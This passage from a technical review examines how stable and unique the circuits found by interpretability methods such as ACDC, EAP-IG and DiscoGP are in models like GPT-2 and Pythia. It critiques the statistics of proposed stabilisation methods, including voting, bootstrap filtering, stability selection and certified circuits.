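Stability doesn't prove uniqueness either. If two edges are perfect substitutes, ACDC with a fixed search order and threshold would keep the same one on every large sample, so its results would be consistent even though the other edge works just as well. To demonstrate non-identifiability, researchers have to produce two different circuits and show that both meet the criteria on the same prompts.

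In an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, and enumerated all the valid explanations of each network. They used two methods, finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting from an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. The networks contained several circuits that made no errors, each circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal causal structure. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

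For example, exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, can be computed in more than one way. One algorithm checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accepts either case. A network with spare neurons could contain both algorithms, and its outputs wouldn't show which one it was using.

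Sampling error can hardly explain the enumeration result, because a Boolean function has only a few possible inputs. The result may not carry over to language models, though. Chen and colleagues point out that the study used simple models and tasks, and did not define a circuit as a set of edges between a transformer's components.

### Circuits that work on each other's inputs

Makou and colleagues looked for redundancy in pretrained language models. Their word-copying task has the same rule for rare and common words, so differences between circuits can't come from the rule. They extracted 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models, five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixture) and three fresh draws of words.

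Circuits from different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference in J was between 0.013 and 0.032, or 8 to 55 shared edges in circuits of 400 to 3,600 edges. The difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps.

The researchers then tested each circuit on words from the other bands.

| Model | J between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands | Accuracy of edges shared by all five conditions |
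|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

The circuits lost at most three percentage points on average when applied to other bands. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialized but don't behave that way. Circuits from repeated draws in the same band were just as interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three draws. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average 0.990 to 1.017 times as accurate on another draw's test data as on their own.

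One asymmetry doesn't show up in the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. The researchers attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, rare-word circuits weren't consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

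The paper's main statistic for individual edges is transfer efficiency. The researchers added condition-specific edges to the core shared by all five conditions and divided the average accuracy gain on the other conditions by the gain on the edges' own condition. This ratio was between 81% and 97%, where 100% would mean that the edges help other conditions as much, on average, as their own. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

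According to the paper, the added edges are those found in only one condition. But in all five models, adding them raises the core to the full circuit's accuracy on the edges' own band, and almost exactly to it on other bands. The researchers therefore probably added every edge in the circuit outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, the 81 to 97% mostly restates the finding that whole circuits work on other bands. That is still good evidence against separate mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about edges unique to one band.

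Other results suggest that those edges are largely noise. In the four models above 70M, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, so adding the edges found in only one or two conditions made almost no difference. Of the edges found in only one condition, 87 to 93% appeared in just one of the three draws. EAP-IG ranked 59 to 84% of them too low to enter a circuit of the same size.

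The strict core, meaning the edges shared by all five conditions, has an accuracy of only 0.12 by itself in Pythia-1.4B, so noise in marginal edges can't be the whole explanation. The edges that some runs leave out must matter jointly. They may form alternative routes or make many weak contributions that add up, but these tests can't distinguish between the two. Makou and colleagues consider their results direct evidence that several subgraphs can do the same job, but only compatible with the stronger claim that the model has multiple independent pathways. Testing that claim would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

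The researchers also ran a test that doesn't use circuits. They replaced the residual stream at the final position of a prompt with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But these figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last of 12 layers in Pythia-160M and the last of 24 in Pythia-410M. The model may already have found the answer by that point, so the swap shows that the model represents a finished answer in the same way across bands, but is weaker evidence that it reaches the answer in the same way.

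### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

The answer depends partly on how researchers run the circuit. In edge-level evaluation, only the selected edges carry clean values. In source-level evaluation, any component with at least one selected outgoing edge sends its clean output along all its edges, so a head with one selected outgoing edge can influence every later component.

The strict core scored 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level but 0.51 to 0.99 at source level, and in Pythia-1.4B the gap was 0.85. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. It also hides differences between circuits, because two circuits with the same sending components behave identically in this evaluation even if they share no edges. According to Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies have evaluated at source level.

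To check that their methods could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers built a task that requires two. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model which rule to follow. Under one rule, the model must copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorized during training. Of the ten small four-layer transformers they trained, seven learned both rules. In six of those, direct ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLP blocks.

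In those six models, circuits from repeated draws under the same cue had an average J of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's data. Circuits for different cues had a J of 0.21, compared with about 0.14 expected from circuit size alone. Their accuracy under the wrong cue was 0.58, close to the chance level of 0.5 for a score that compares the two rules' answers. Adding the edges specific to one rule didn't help with the other (transfer efficiency was about −0.06). The methods can therefore detect a complete separation between mechanisms. The control doesn't test whether they can distinguish two mechanisms that share most of their steps, which would be harder.

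A small difference between frequency bands remains, and it may be real. Circuits were 0.016 to 0.029 more accurate on their own band than on others, which is close to the smallest advantage the experiment could reliably detect. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to corrupted values, because it disappears when zeros are used instead. But with zeros, the added edges improved accuracy by at most 0.004 in the three largest models, which left hardly any room for an advantage to appear. With average values, the advantage wasn't statistically significant, but its estimated size in those models was 0.05 to 0.07, larger than with corrupted values.

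The circuits also include each edge at all positions in the prompt or at none, so the transfer test wouldn't show whether the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words. The models reach their final prediction in later layers when the words are rare, so frequency does affect processing in at least one way. The agreement experiment supports the main result, with transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99, but it uses the same five models. Word frequency has little effect on which circuit the copying task needs, though other changes to the prompt could have a larger effect.

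### Two circuits with 4% overlap

Repeated runs show what a method happens to find. Chen and colleagues instead searched deliberately for circuits that differ. They used DiscoGP, a mask-training method that replaces everything outside the circuit with zeros, and added a penalty for reusing edges:

penalty = (λ/n) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over the edges e in earlier circuits

Here n is the number of edges in the graph, lₑ is the learned value that determines how likely edge e is to be kept, σ converts lₑ to a number between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

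One paper reports two circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small, one with 1,158 edges and the other with 1,289. Both answered every prompt correctly, but they shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.041. The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, although random circuits of the same sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, it found pairs of circuits with similarities between 0.05 and 0.11 and accuracies above 91%.

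These pairs are strong evidence of non-identifiability under the criteria used. Both circuits in each pair solve the same task with high accuracy, so neither sampling error nor poor performance explains the difference. The search rewarded low overlap, so the overlap in these pairs can't be used to estimate how much ordinary runs would differ.

Non-identifiability also depends on how strict the criteria are. With Bhaskar and colleagues' method on IOI, the lowest J between two seeds fell from 0.34 to 0.064 when circuits no longer had to match the model's full next-token distribution and only had to favour the right answer, which many more circuits can do.

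Chen and colleagues go further and argue that the alternative circuits are all present and active during normal operation. Their own results give some reason to doubt this. Removing one of the two IOI circuits, P, from the full model lowers accuracy to 46%, about the chance level, even though 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the other circuit, Q, remain. If Q worked independently of P, the model should have kept working. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or Q works only when other edges are absent. The training objective also rewards circuits whose removal ruins performance, so the drop in accuracy may be partly a product of the search.

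A subnetwork can perform a task in isolation even if the full model doesn't use it for that task. Searching for a mask, which selects the parts of the network to keep, can itself create the ability. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a large image network with random, untrained weights contains subnetworks that classify images about as well as a smaller trained network. The comparison with IOI circuits is loose, because GPT-2 small is trained and the circuits are sparse, but it shows why a circuit's good performance alone is weak evidence of how the full model does the task.

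The paper's smallest circuit illustrates the same problem. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 IOI circuits found with the overlap penalty. A circuit of only three of these edges still reached 86.7% accuracy. The three edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output.

Since the head's query and key receive only zeros, its attention can't depend on the names and should be spread evenly over the prompt. Kevin Wang and colleagues had classified it as a negative head, meaning that it lowers the logits of names it attends to. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would probably lower "John" more and leave "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit gets the answer by a shortcut, without searching for the correct name. An accuracy score that compares only the two names can't distinguish this shortcut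 from the model's usual method.

A theoretical argument in the paper explains why alternatives should be common. Suppose each edge contributes a fixed vector vₑ to the signal that determines the answer, and the contributions add up:

r(C) = Σ vₑ, summed over the edges e in circuit C

GPT-2 small has more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ possible subsets of 1,000 edges, so many different subsets must produce almost the same sum of contributions. If the model scores the right answer far enough above the others, these small differences don't change its prediction. This argument assumes that contributions are roughly linear, but in a real network one edge's effect depends on the others. It also concerns only the final signal. Two subsets with the same sum may have different intermediate steps, so a criterion that covered those steps would rule out many of the alternatives.

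### Circuits that follow the template

Real variation is most plausible when the wording or structure of the prompt changes. As described earlier, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups by template, with almost no overlap between the groups. The paper reports that circuits also depended on the template for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-160M, and for IOI and greater-than in both models.

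In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on IOI. Their method, ACC++, traces signals between components in a single pass through the model. IOI prompts come in two name orders. The correct name comes first in ABBA prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave …", and second in BABA prompts, which begin "When John and Mary …". The circuits differed mainly by name order in GPT-2 and mainly by wording in Pythia. ACC++ uses neither patching nor gradient estimates, so errors in them can't easily explain the pattern.

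*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because a task can be phrased in endlessly many ways. The paper also questions whether intervening on a task's circuit can reliably steer a model. In one example, patching a circuit found on one prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs on another, but it shifted the model towards singular verbs.

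The dependence on templates seems real, but the conclusion is too strong. An unlimited number of templates doesn't imply an unlimited number of circuits. The 1,000 agreement prompts formed only two groups, so a few circuits might cover most phrasings. No finite set of experiments can guarantee how a circuit will behave on a new phrasing, but that limit applies to any empirical claim about a model.

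Low overlap also doesn't show that the template circuits do different things, since two IOI circuits with a J of 0.041 worked on the same prompts. To show real variation, researchers would need to run each template's circuit on the other template's prompts and find that it failed. Makou and colleagues note that Franco and colleagues didn't test this. The plural-verb example is a failure of transfer, but it is only one case.

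Chen and colleagues provide indirect evidence that name order makes a real difference. When they prohibited the three edges of their smallest circuit, mask training could no longer find an IOI circuit with more than 80% accuracy. When they ran the search separately for ABBA and BABA prompts, it found good circuits for each without those edges. If either circuit also worked on the other name order, it would have solved the combined task, where the search found no good circuit. The search could have missed one, but more likely the two circuits aren't interchangeable. This evidence only covers circuits that avoid those three edges.

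Some IOI circuits have perfect accuracy on the combined task, so a single circuit can cover several templates. Such a circuit may, however, combine several mechanisms and not correspond to a single algorithm.

A model trained differently might use one circuit for every template. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* examined models trained with most of their weights set to zero, a technique meant to produce smaller and clearer circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser. But in the paper's comparison, overlap between circuits for different tasks rose about as much, so the models may have reused their few remaining components for everything.

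The paper also suggests defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Researchers could use this definition to group prompts, but it would make "each task has one circuit" true by definition. They would then need to find out how many of these tasks make up a task as people define it, such as IOI.

### Consistency as a property of the model

Variation between circuits can also tell us about the model. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) treats consistency across inputs as a sign that a model has learned a general method. A model that adds numbers with one procedure should use the same components for short and long numbers.

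Sun scores every edge on each subtask and keeps the full list of scores, called a soft circuit, instead of selecting a subset. For a threshold ε, a model is circuit-stable if

E[K(c, c′)] > ε

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers. Here c and c′ are the soft circuits for two randomly drawn subtasks, K is their similarity, and the average gives more weight to common subtasks. For K, Sun uses Spearman's rank correlation.

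The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, on addition problems with one to eight digits in each number. At a correlation of 0.6, the 64 resulting subtasks formed roughly five clusters, and problems with a longer first number were separate from those with a longer second number. The model was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and swapping the lengths changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points for some combinations. Sun infers that the model hasn't fully learned that order doesn't matter in addition.

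Real variation is more plausible here than in the word-frequency study, because the model's accuracy changes with its edge scores. In that study's copying task, the four larger Pythia models scored at least 92.9% on every frequency band, so there was no difference in behaviour for separate mechanisms to explain. Random noise is also unlikely to produce the clusters seen here, which match number length.

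The correlations are harder to interpret because Sun computed one soft circuit for each subtask, so the clusters don't show how closely two runs on the same subtask would agree. If repeated runs correlated at 0.95, a correlation of 0.6 between subtasks would be a large drop, but if they correlated at 0.65, most of the disagreement could be noise. The correlations also cover all of the model's roughly 79,000 edges, most of which probably have little to do with addition.

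### Testing one fixed circuit

Another approach is to start from a published circuit and test whether it has the properties a mechanism should have. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) developed three strict tests for this.

The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit and the full model on each prompt. If they are equivalent, each should beat the other about half the time:

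|P(circuit beats model) − ½| ≤ ε

With the paper's tolerance of ε = 0.1, the circuit must outperform the original model on 40 to 60% of prompts. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are statistically related to the original model's. If they are, some relevant information lies outside the circuit. The minimality test removes one circuit edge and compares the change in score with the change from removing an edge on a randomly added path. The researchers assume these random edges are irrelevant, so a circuit edge that matters no more than they do is probably unnecessary.

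Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights a program had set to carry out a known algorithm, and these behaved as expected. Of the four circuits found by hand in trained models, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and the Python documentation circuit passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests. The researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the greater-than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

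However, the IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. A circuit can therefore be far more faithful than a random one and still contain many unnecessary edges.

These tests can show whether a particular circuit closely matches the model, whether relevant information remains outside it and whether it has obvious surplus edges. They don't search for other circuits, so they can't show that a circuit is the only one. In a network that can do the task with either A or B, a circuit with only A would match the model and contain nothing unnecessary. Only the independence test might reveal the problem, because the model would still work with B after A was removed. But this test can also miss alternatives. Removing circuit P from GPT-2 small reduced IOI accuracy to about chance, even though circuit Q, which is almost entirely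 different, also solves the task.

Using corrupted values to remove edges, Shi and colleagues found that removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. The remaining edges may push the output towards a wrong answer when the circuit is no longer there to counteract them. A large drop in performance after removal therefore does not cleanly measure how much of the mechanism the circuit contains.

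Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't reveal a difference, and a small dataset may not be able to. The researchers didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real failure. The tests also assume that the circuit was fixed in advance. A circuit tested on the same prompts used to select it may do well partly because the selection fitted those prompts. Testing on fresh prompts avoids this, but the result still applies only to that circuit, not to whatever the next run would return.

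### What different claims need

Claims that a particular edge belongs to the mechanism are the most vulnerable to instability. In the word-frequency study, 27% to 79% of edges appeared in only one or two of three repeated extractions, depending on the model and band. If an edge appears in most extractions, its inclusion is not a fluke of one sample, but researchers still need to ablate it directly to show that it matters. Claims that an edge is not involved need even more care, because a method may have omitted the edge only because it had already kept a substitute.

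Claims about heads are usually safer than claims about edges. In each round of extractions that Makou and colleagues ran on Pythia-1.4B, only about 27% of the edges found appeared in all five conditions. Yet all 25 heads with the attention pattern typical of copying were in the core that the conditions shared. The circuits largely contained the same important heads but connected them differently. Source-level evaluation is reasonable evidence that a set of heads is sufficient, but it isn't evidence for the particular edges between them.

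A head can also do the same job using different information. Franco and colleagues found that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 copies the correct name to the output in both ABBA and BABA prompts, but responds to different incoming signals in each. A description of how the head finds the name may therefore be true for only one name order.

To claim that two conditions use different circuits, a researcher needs a baseline from repeated runs within each condition. A J of 0.37 between rare and common words is low, but repeated runs on the same band reach only 0.39. In the two-rule control, by contrast, J fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules. Even a reliable drop shows only that the edge lists differ, so a claim about different mechanisms also needs a transfer test.

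Combining several models in one comparison can also mislead. Across all five Pythia models, the share of edges common to every condition had a correlation of 0.96 with relative circuit size, but within individual models the correlation averaged 0.01. The apparent relationship came entirely from differences between the models.

A claim about an algorithm depends less on the exact edges, because different circuits can carry out the same steps. But a stable circuit doesn't establish the algorithm, since one circuit can have several interpretations. The best test is a prompt on which the proposed algorithm predicts something unexpected. On the usual account of IOI, the model detects the repeated name and suppresses it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes prompts that break this rule, such as one that contains "Mary" three times and "John"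 twice and ends with "John gave a drink to". If the model suppresses whichever name appears most often, it should answer "John". The three-edge shortcut should also produce "John", if the explanation above is correct. A model that still answers "Mary" must be doing something else, even if discovery methods consistently return the same circuit on ordinary IOI prompts.

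## Can circuit discovery be made more stable?

Most attempts to reduce disagreement between runs either change how a method scores and filters edges or combine many runs into one circuit. A few also offer a mathematical guarantee about the result. None can remove differences that come from the model itself, such as the template effects in the last section.

### Better edge scores

EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradient at every step between the corrupted and clean prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which instead weights each gradient by how far the edge's value actually moves during that step. Let a be one of the numbers that an edge carries, aᵏ its value after k of K equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and gᵏ the gradient of the metric with respect to a at that point. The two scores are

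EAP-IG = Σₖ gᵏ × (aᴷ − a⁰)/K

CEAP = Σₖ gᵏ × (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ), both for k = 0, …, K − 1

In both methods, an edge's score is the sum over all the numbers it carries.

The paper's proof includes an example where this matters. The output is the sum of two branches, and the input moves in three steps.

| Step | Branch 1 moves by | Gradient for branch 1 | Branch 2 moves by | Gradient for branch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
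| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 2/3 and branch 2 changes it by 1, which are exactly the scores CEAP gives. EAP-IG gives branch 1 a score of 10/9 and branch 2 a score of 1, so it ranks them the wrong way round. Branch 1 does most of its moving in step 2, when the output doesn't respond to it, but EAP-IG gives that step no extra weight. (The paper prints 10/3 and 3 because its calculation drops a factor of three from both scores, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

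CEAP provably ranks branches correctly when the output is a plain sum of their separate effects. The residual stream is such a sum, but later layers mix its terms, so the proof doesn't cover a whole transformer. The proof also doesn't show that accurate scores have low variance, since even exact scores differ from prompt to prompt. CEAP could still improve stability if EAP-IG's weighting errors vary from prompt to prompt, because removing them would remove some of the variation. The paper calls EAP-IG a noisy version of CEAP, but the overlap experiments don't isolate that noise.

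Those experiments used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on subject-verb agreement, IOI and greater-than. For each template, the researchers ran both methods on four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits at a range of sizes. CEAP's average Jaccard index was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. The abstract says CEAP can "substantially lessen" the variance from resampling, but the paper plots a separate curve for each template, reports no average gain, and describes the curves more modestly.

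CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so the extra stability did not come from choosing edges irrelevant to the task. They weren't consistently better, though. In GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached a given level of faithfulness with fewer edges on nearly all the agreement templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. The paper's explanation for the mixed results is that both methods compute scores while all the edges change together, whereas a faithfulness test holds the excluded edges at their corrupted values.

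CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG, because it needs the same passes through the model and the only extra work is tracking how each value changes between steps. The experiments used 200 steps for both methods, compared with five in Hanna and colleagues' version of EAP-IG, so they don't show whether CEAP is still more stable with five. CEAP also misses effects that come from sudden jumps, for instance in models that keep only the strongest few activations and set the rest to zero.

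### Dropping edges with uncertain signs

Nikankin and colleagues keep EAP-IG's scores but filter out edges that might help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. They draw ten bootstrap samples, each as large as the original dataset, and calculate every edge's average score in each sample. If μ is the mean of an edge's ten averages and σ is their standard deviation, the filter uses the interval

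μ ± 1.96σ/√10

and keeps the edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a fixed threshold on the side that matches the sign of μ.

This interval is too narrow to show that the sign is reliable. The standard deviation σ estimates how much the edge's average would vary between datasets of this size. Dividing by √10 gives the uncertainty about the mean of the bootstrap averages. That uncertainty shrinks as the researcher adds resamples, even without new prompts. With a threshold of zero, an edge passes if μ is more than 0.62σ from zero. If an edge's true mean were 0.62σ from zero, its average would have the opposite sign in about 27% of fresh datasets. More than half of edges with a true mean of zero would also pass, compared with about 5% if the interval were μ ± 1.96σ.

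Nikankin and colleagues tested the filter on the interpretability benchmark MIB, which plots the faithfulness of circuits against their size. MIB's two scores are CPR, the area under that curve (higher is better), and CMD, the area between the curve and the ideal value of 1 (lower is better). The table gives results on the validation sets.

| Model and task | CPR without filter | CPR with filter | CMD without filter | CMD with filter |
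|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four. CPR can improve while CMD worsens because CPR keeps rising when a circuit outperforms the full model. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, and the unfiltered circuits already score above that. The rise in CPR therefore shows that the filtered circuits perform the task more strongly, not that they resemble the model more closely. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, the distance from the model grew elevenfold, possibly because the filter removed so many edges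 that even the largest circuits could no longer reproduce the model's behaviour.

The CPR gains were less consistent on the test sets, where the researchers combined the filter with an optimisation method that chooses the highest-scoring connected set of edges. CPR rose in four cases and fell in two. For CMD, they chose a combination without the filter.

They counted how many edges changed sign but did not report whether filtered circuits from different samples overlap more than unfiltered ones. The filter may well increase overlap, but the benchmark scores don't measure it. A direct test would be to split the prompts in half, apply the filter separately to each half, and compare the resulting circuits.

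Such a test needn't take much computation. An edge's EAP-IG score on one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts in the dataset, so a program can score each prompt once, store the scores and resample them as often as needed. For GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts, it would store about 32 million scores.

### Voting over repeated runs

Researchers can also run discovery several times and keep the edges that most runs select. Makou and colleagues did this with their three ACDC runs for each band of word frequencies. The majority vote increased accuracy by about five percentage points. It hardly changed how well edges from one band worked on the others, which supports their view that much of the variation between runs is noise.

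The result shows that voting can improve a circuit, but it doesn't measure how stable the voted circuit is. Three runs per band produce only one voted circuit for each band, so there is no second one from fresh runs to compare it with. If the runs are independent, the likely effect on stability can be estimated with simple probability. The table shows how often a majority vote keeps an edge, given how often single runs select it.

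| Selected in single runs | Vote over 3 runs | Vote over 11 runs | Vote over 101 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A majority vote over three runs makes fairly reliable edges more reliable but barely affects borderline ones. An edge with exactly even odds of being included in each run still has even odds after the vote, however many runs there are.

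The runs are independent only if each one uses fresh prompts. Runs that resample the same dataset share its peculiarities, so adding more resamples makes the vote more repeatable on that dataset but no more likely to agree with a vote on another dataset.

Voting with ACDC takes a lot of compute. Makou and colleagues used 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or nearly ten per circuit, so an 11-run vote would take more than 100 GPU-hours.

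Requiring more conditions to agree on an edge doesn't necessarily improve the result, as the poor accuracy of the edges shared by all five conditions showed. The larger set shared by at least three conditions performed much better, and it also overlapped more between frequency bands than the full circuits did. In Pythia-1.4B, its average J was 0.656, compared with 0.366 for the full circuits. Some of that increase is automatic, because choosing edges that appear in most conditions necessarily raises the overlap between conditions.

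### How many false edges survive a vote?

Voting has a theoretical basis in stability selection, which the statisticians Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010 for choosing variables in a predictive model. Their procedure runs a selection method on many random halves of the data and keeps every variable that it selects in at least a fraction π of them. Applied to edges, their result says that, under certain assumptions, the expected number of false edges in the final circuit is at most

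q² / ((2π − 1)p)

where p is the number of edges in the graph and q is the average number that the method selects from each half. With GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, q = 200 and π = 0.9, the limit is about 1.5 false edges.

The reasoning starts with pairs of halves that have no prompts in common:

1. Suppose all irrelevant edges are equally likely to be selected, and the method does no worse than guessing. An irrelevant edge then has a chance of at most q/p of being selected from one half, or about 0.6% here.
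2. The two halves are independent, so its chance of being selected from both is at most (q/p)², or about 0.004%.
3. An edge that appears in 90% of all the halves must appear in both halves of at least 80% of the pairs. In general, this share is 2π − 1.
4. The chance that an irrelevant edge does so is at most its average share divided by the required share, or (q/p)²/(2π − 1).
5. Multiplying by p, since at most p edges are irrelevant, gives the formula.

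The limit rises quickly with circuit size because q is squared. It is 154 false edges at q = 2,000 and about 1,385 at q = 6,000, or 23% of the edges selected in each run, so the guarantee is useful mainly for small circuits.

The assumption behind the first step also fits transformers poorly. Its formal version, exchangeability, requires that swapping the labels of irrelevant edges would not change the pattern of selections. But edges out of a component with large outputs may have noisier scores than others, and the scores of edges through the same node tend to rise and fall together. Bias in the scores is a more serious problem. If EAP consistently overestimates 50 irrelevant edges, it may select all 50 on every half of the data, and then voting across the halves will not remove them.

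In 2013, Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth showed that a similar limit holds without exchangeability if it applies to edges that the underlying method would rarely select, rather than irrelevant ones. The theory then applies more widely, but an irrelevant edge that the method always selects no longer counts as a mistake.

Redundancy causes a different problem. A vote can discard every member of an interchangeable set, as in the earlier example of three alternative routes. The limit still holds because it covers only false inclusions. The final circuit could be stable and contain almost no false edges, but still fail to perform the task.

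Researchers could look for pairs of interchangeable edges before discarding any. When two edges each appear in half the runs, at least one would appear in about 75% of runs if they were independent, and in every run if they were perfect substitutes. Researchers could report a pair of perfect substitutes as a single unit. In the greater-than results of Méloux and colleagues, 231 edges appeared in at least 10% of circuits, so checking every pair would take only 26,565 comparisons. Larger groups of alternatives would be harder to find.

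### Agreement across pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) votes over pruning thresholds instead of samples of prompts. It uses an attribution graph instead of the computational graph used so far. An attribution graph describes how the model processes one prompt. Most of its nodes are features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network called a transcoder has learned to recognise. Each edge is weighted by the direct effect of one node on another.

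A pruning configuration consists of two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. Each sets the share of total influence that the remaining nodes or edges must account for. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several configurations and gives each edge a stability score, the fraction of configurations that keep it. The consensus circuit contains only the edges with a score of 1. Edges with a score between 0.5 and 1 are "contingent", and the method treats those below 0.5 as noise.

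A consensus across configurations is useful only if they are not nested. With node and edge thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), for example, each configuration keeps everything the one before it keeps, so the edges common to all three are just those of the first, strictest configuration. The consensus then adds nothing to a single run at that setting, as Parekh found on all 70 prompts tested with nested configurations.

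The solution is to tighten one threshold while loosening the other. For example, (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes and fewer edges. With nine such configurations, the consensus differed from every individual configuration on 42 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and all 20 in Llama-3.2-1B. Circuits from different configurations had an average J of about a third.

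*CIRCUS* reports in its ICML 2026 abstract that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union of all the circuits and retains 86% of the full graph's influence. A preprint puts the size ratio at about 40. The ratio reflects the range of configurations more than the model, because adding a loose configuration can enlarge the union and adding a strict one can shrink the consensus.

"Influence retained" is the share of the graph's total absolute edge weight that lies in the circuit. It doesn't measure a causal effect, so the preprint also includes a patching test on 20 prompts. Parekh copied the activations of the consensus circuit's nodes from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Patching these nodes moved the output 57% as far as patching every node in the union, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

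The comparisons with other edge sets are less convincing. According to the preprint, the consensus beat an equal number of high-influence edges from the union on 47 of 50 Gemma prompts, but beat random edges from the union on only 37. These results can't be based on influence retained as the paper defines it, because a random fortieth of the union would contain only about a fortieth of its influence, while the consensus retains 81% of the whole graph's. The win rates probably use another measure, which makes them hard to interpret. The ICML abstract reports an advantage on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts, which match the preprint's win rates against high-influence edges.

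CIRCUS computes the attribution graph only once, and pruning it nine times and building the consensus added just 0.19 seconds, or 5.5%, to the running time. But it only addresses sensitivity to thresholds on a single prompt, so an edge with a perfect stability score could be missing from the graph for another prompt. As Parekh acknowledges, the error bound from stability selection doesn't apply, because the configurations are chosen by hand and aren't random samples of data.

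### What formal guarantees cover

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee about changes to the set of prompts. Their procedure can wrap around any discovery method whose result doesn't depend on the order of the prompts:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with a fixed probability d.
2. Run the discovery method on the prompts that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each edge appears.
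4. Keep an edge if there is strong statistical evidence that its true inclusion frequency is above a threshold τ, rule it out if there is equally strong evidence that its exclusion frequency is above τ, and otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the edges kept in the last step. For these edges, the guarantee covers any combination of up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts, where

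r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

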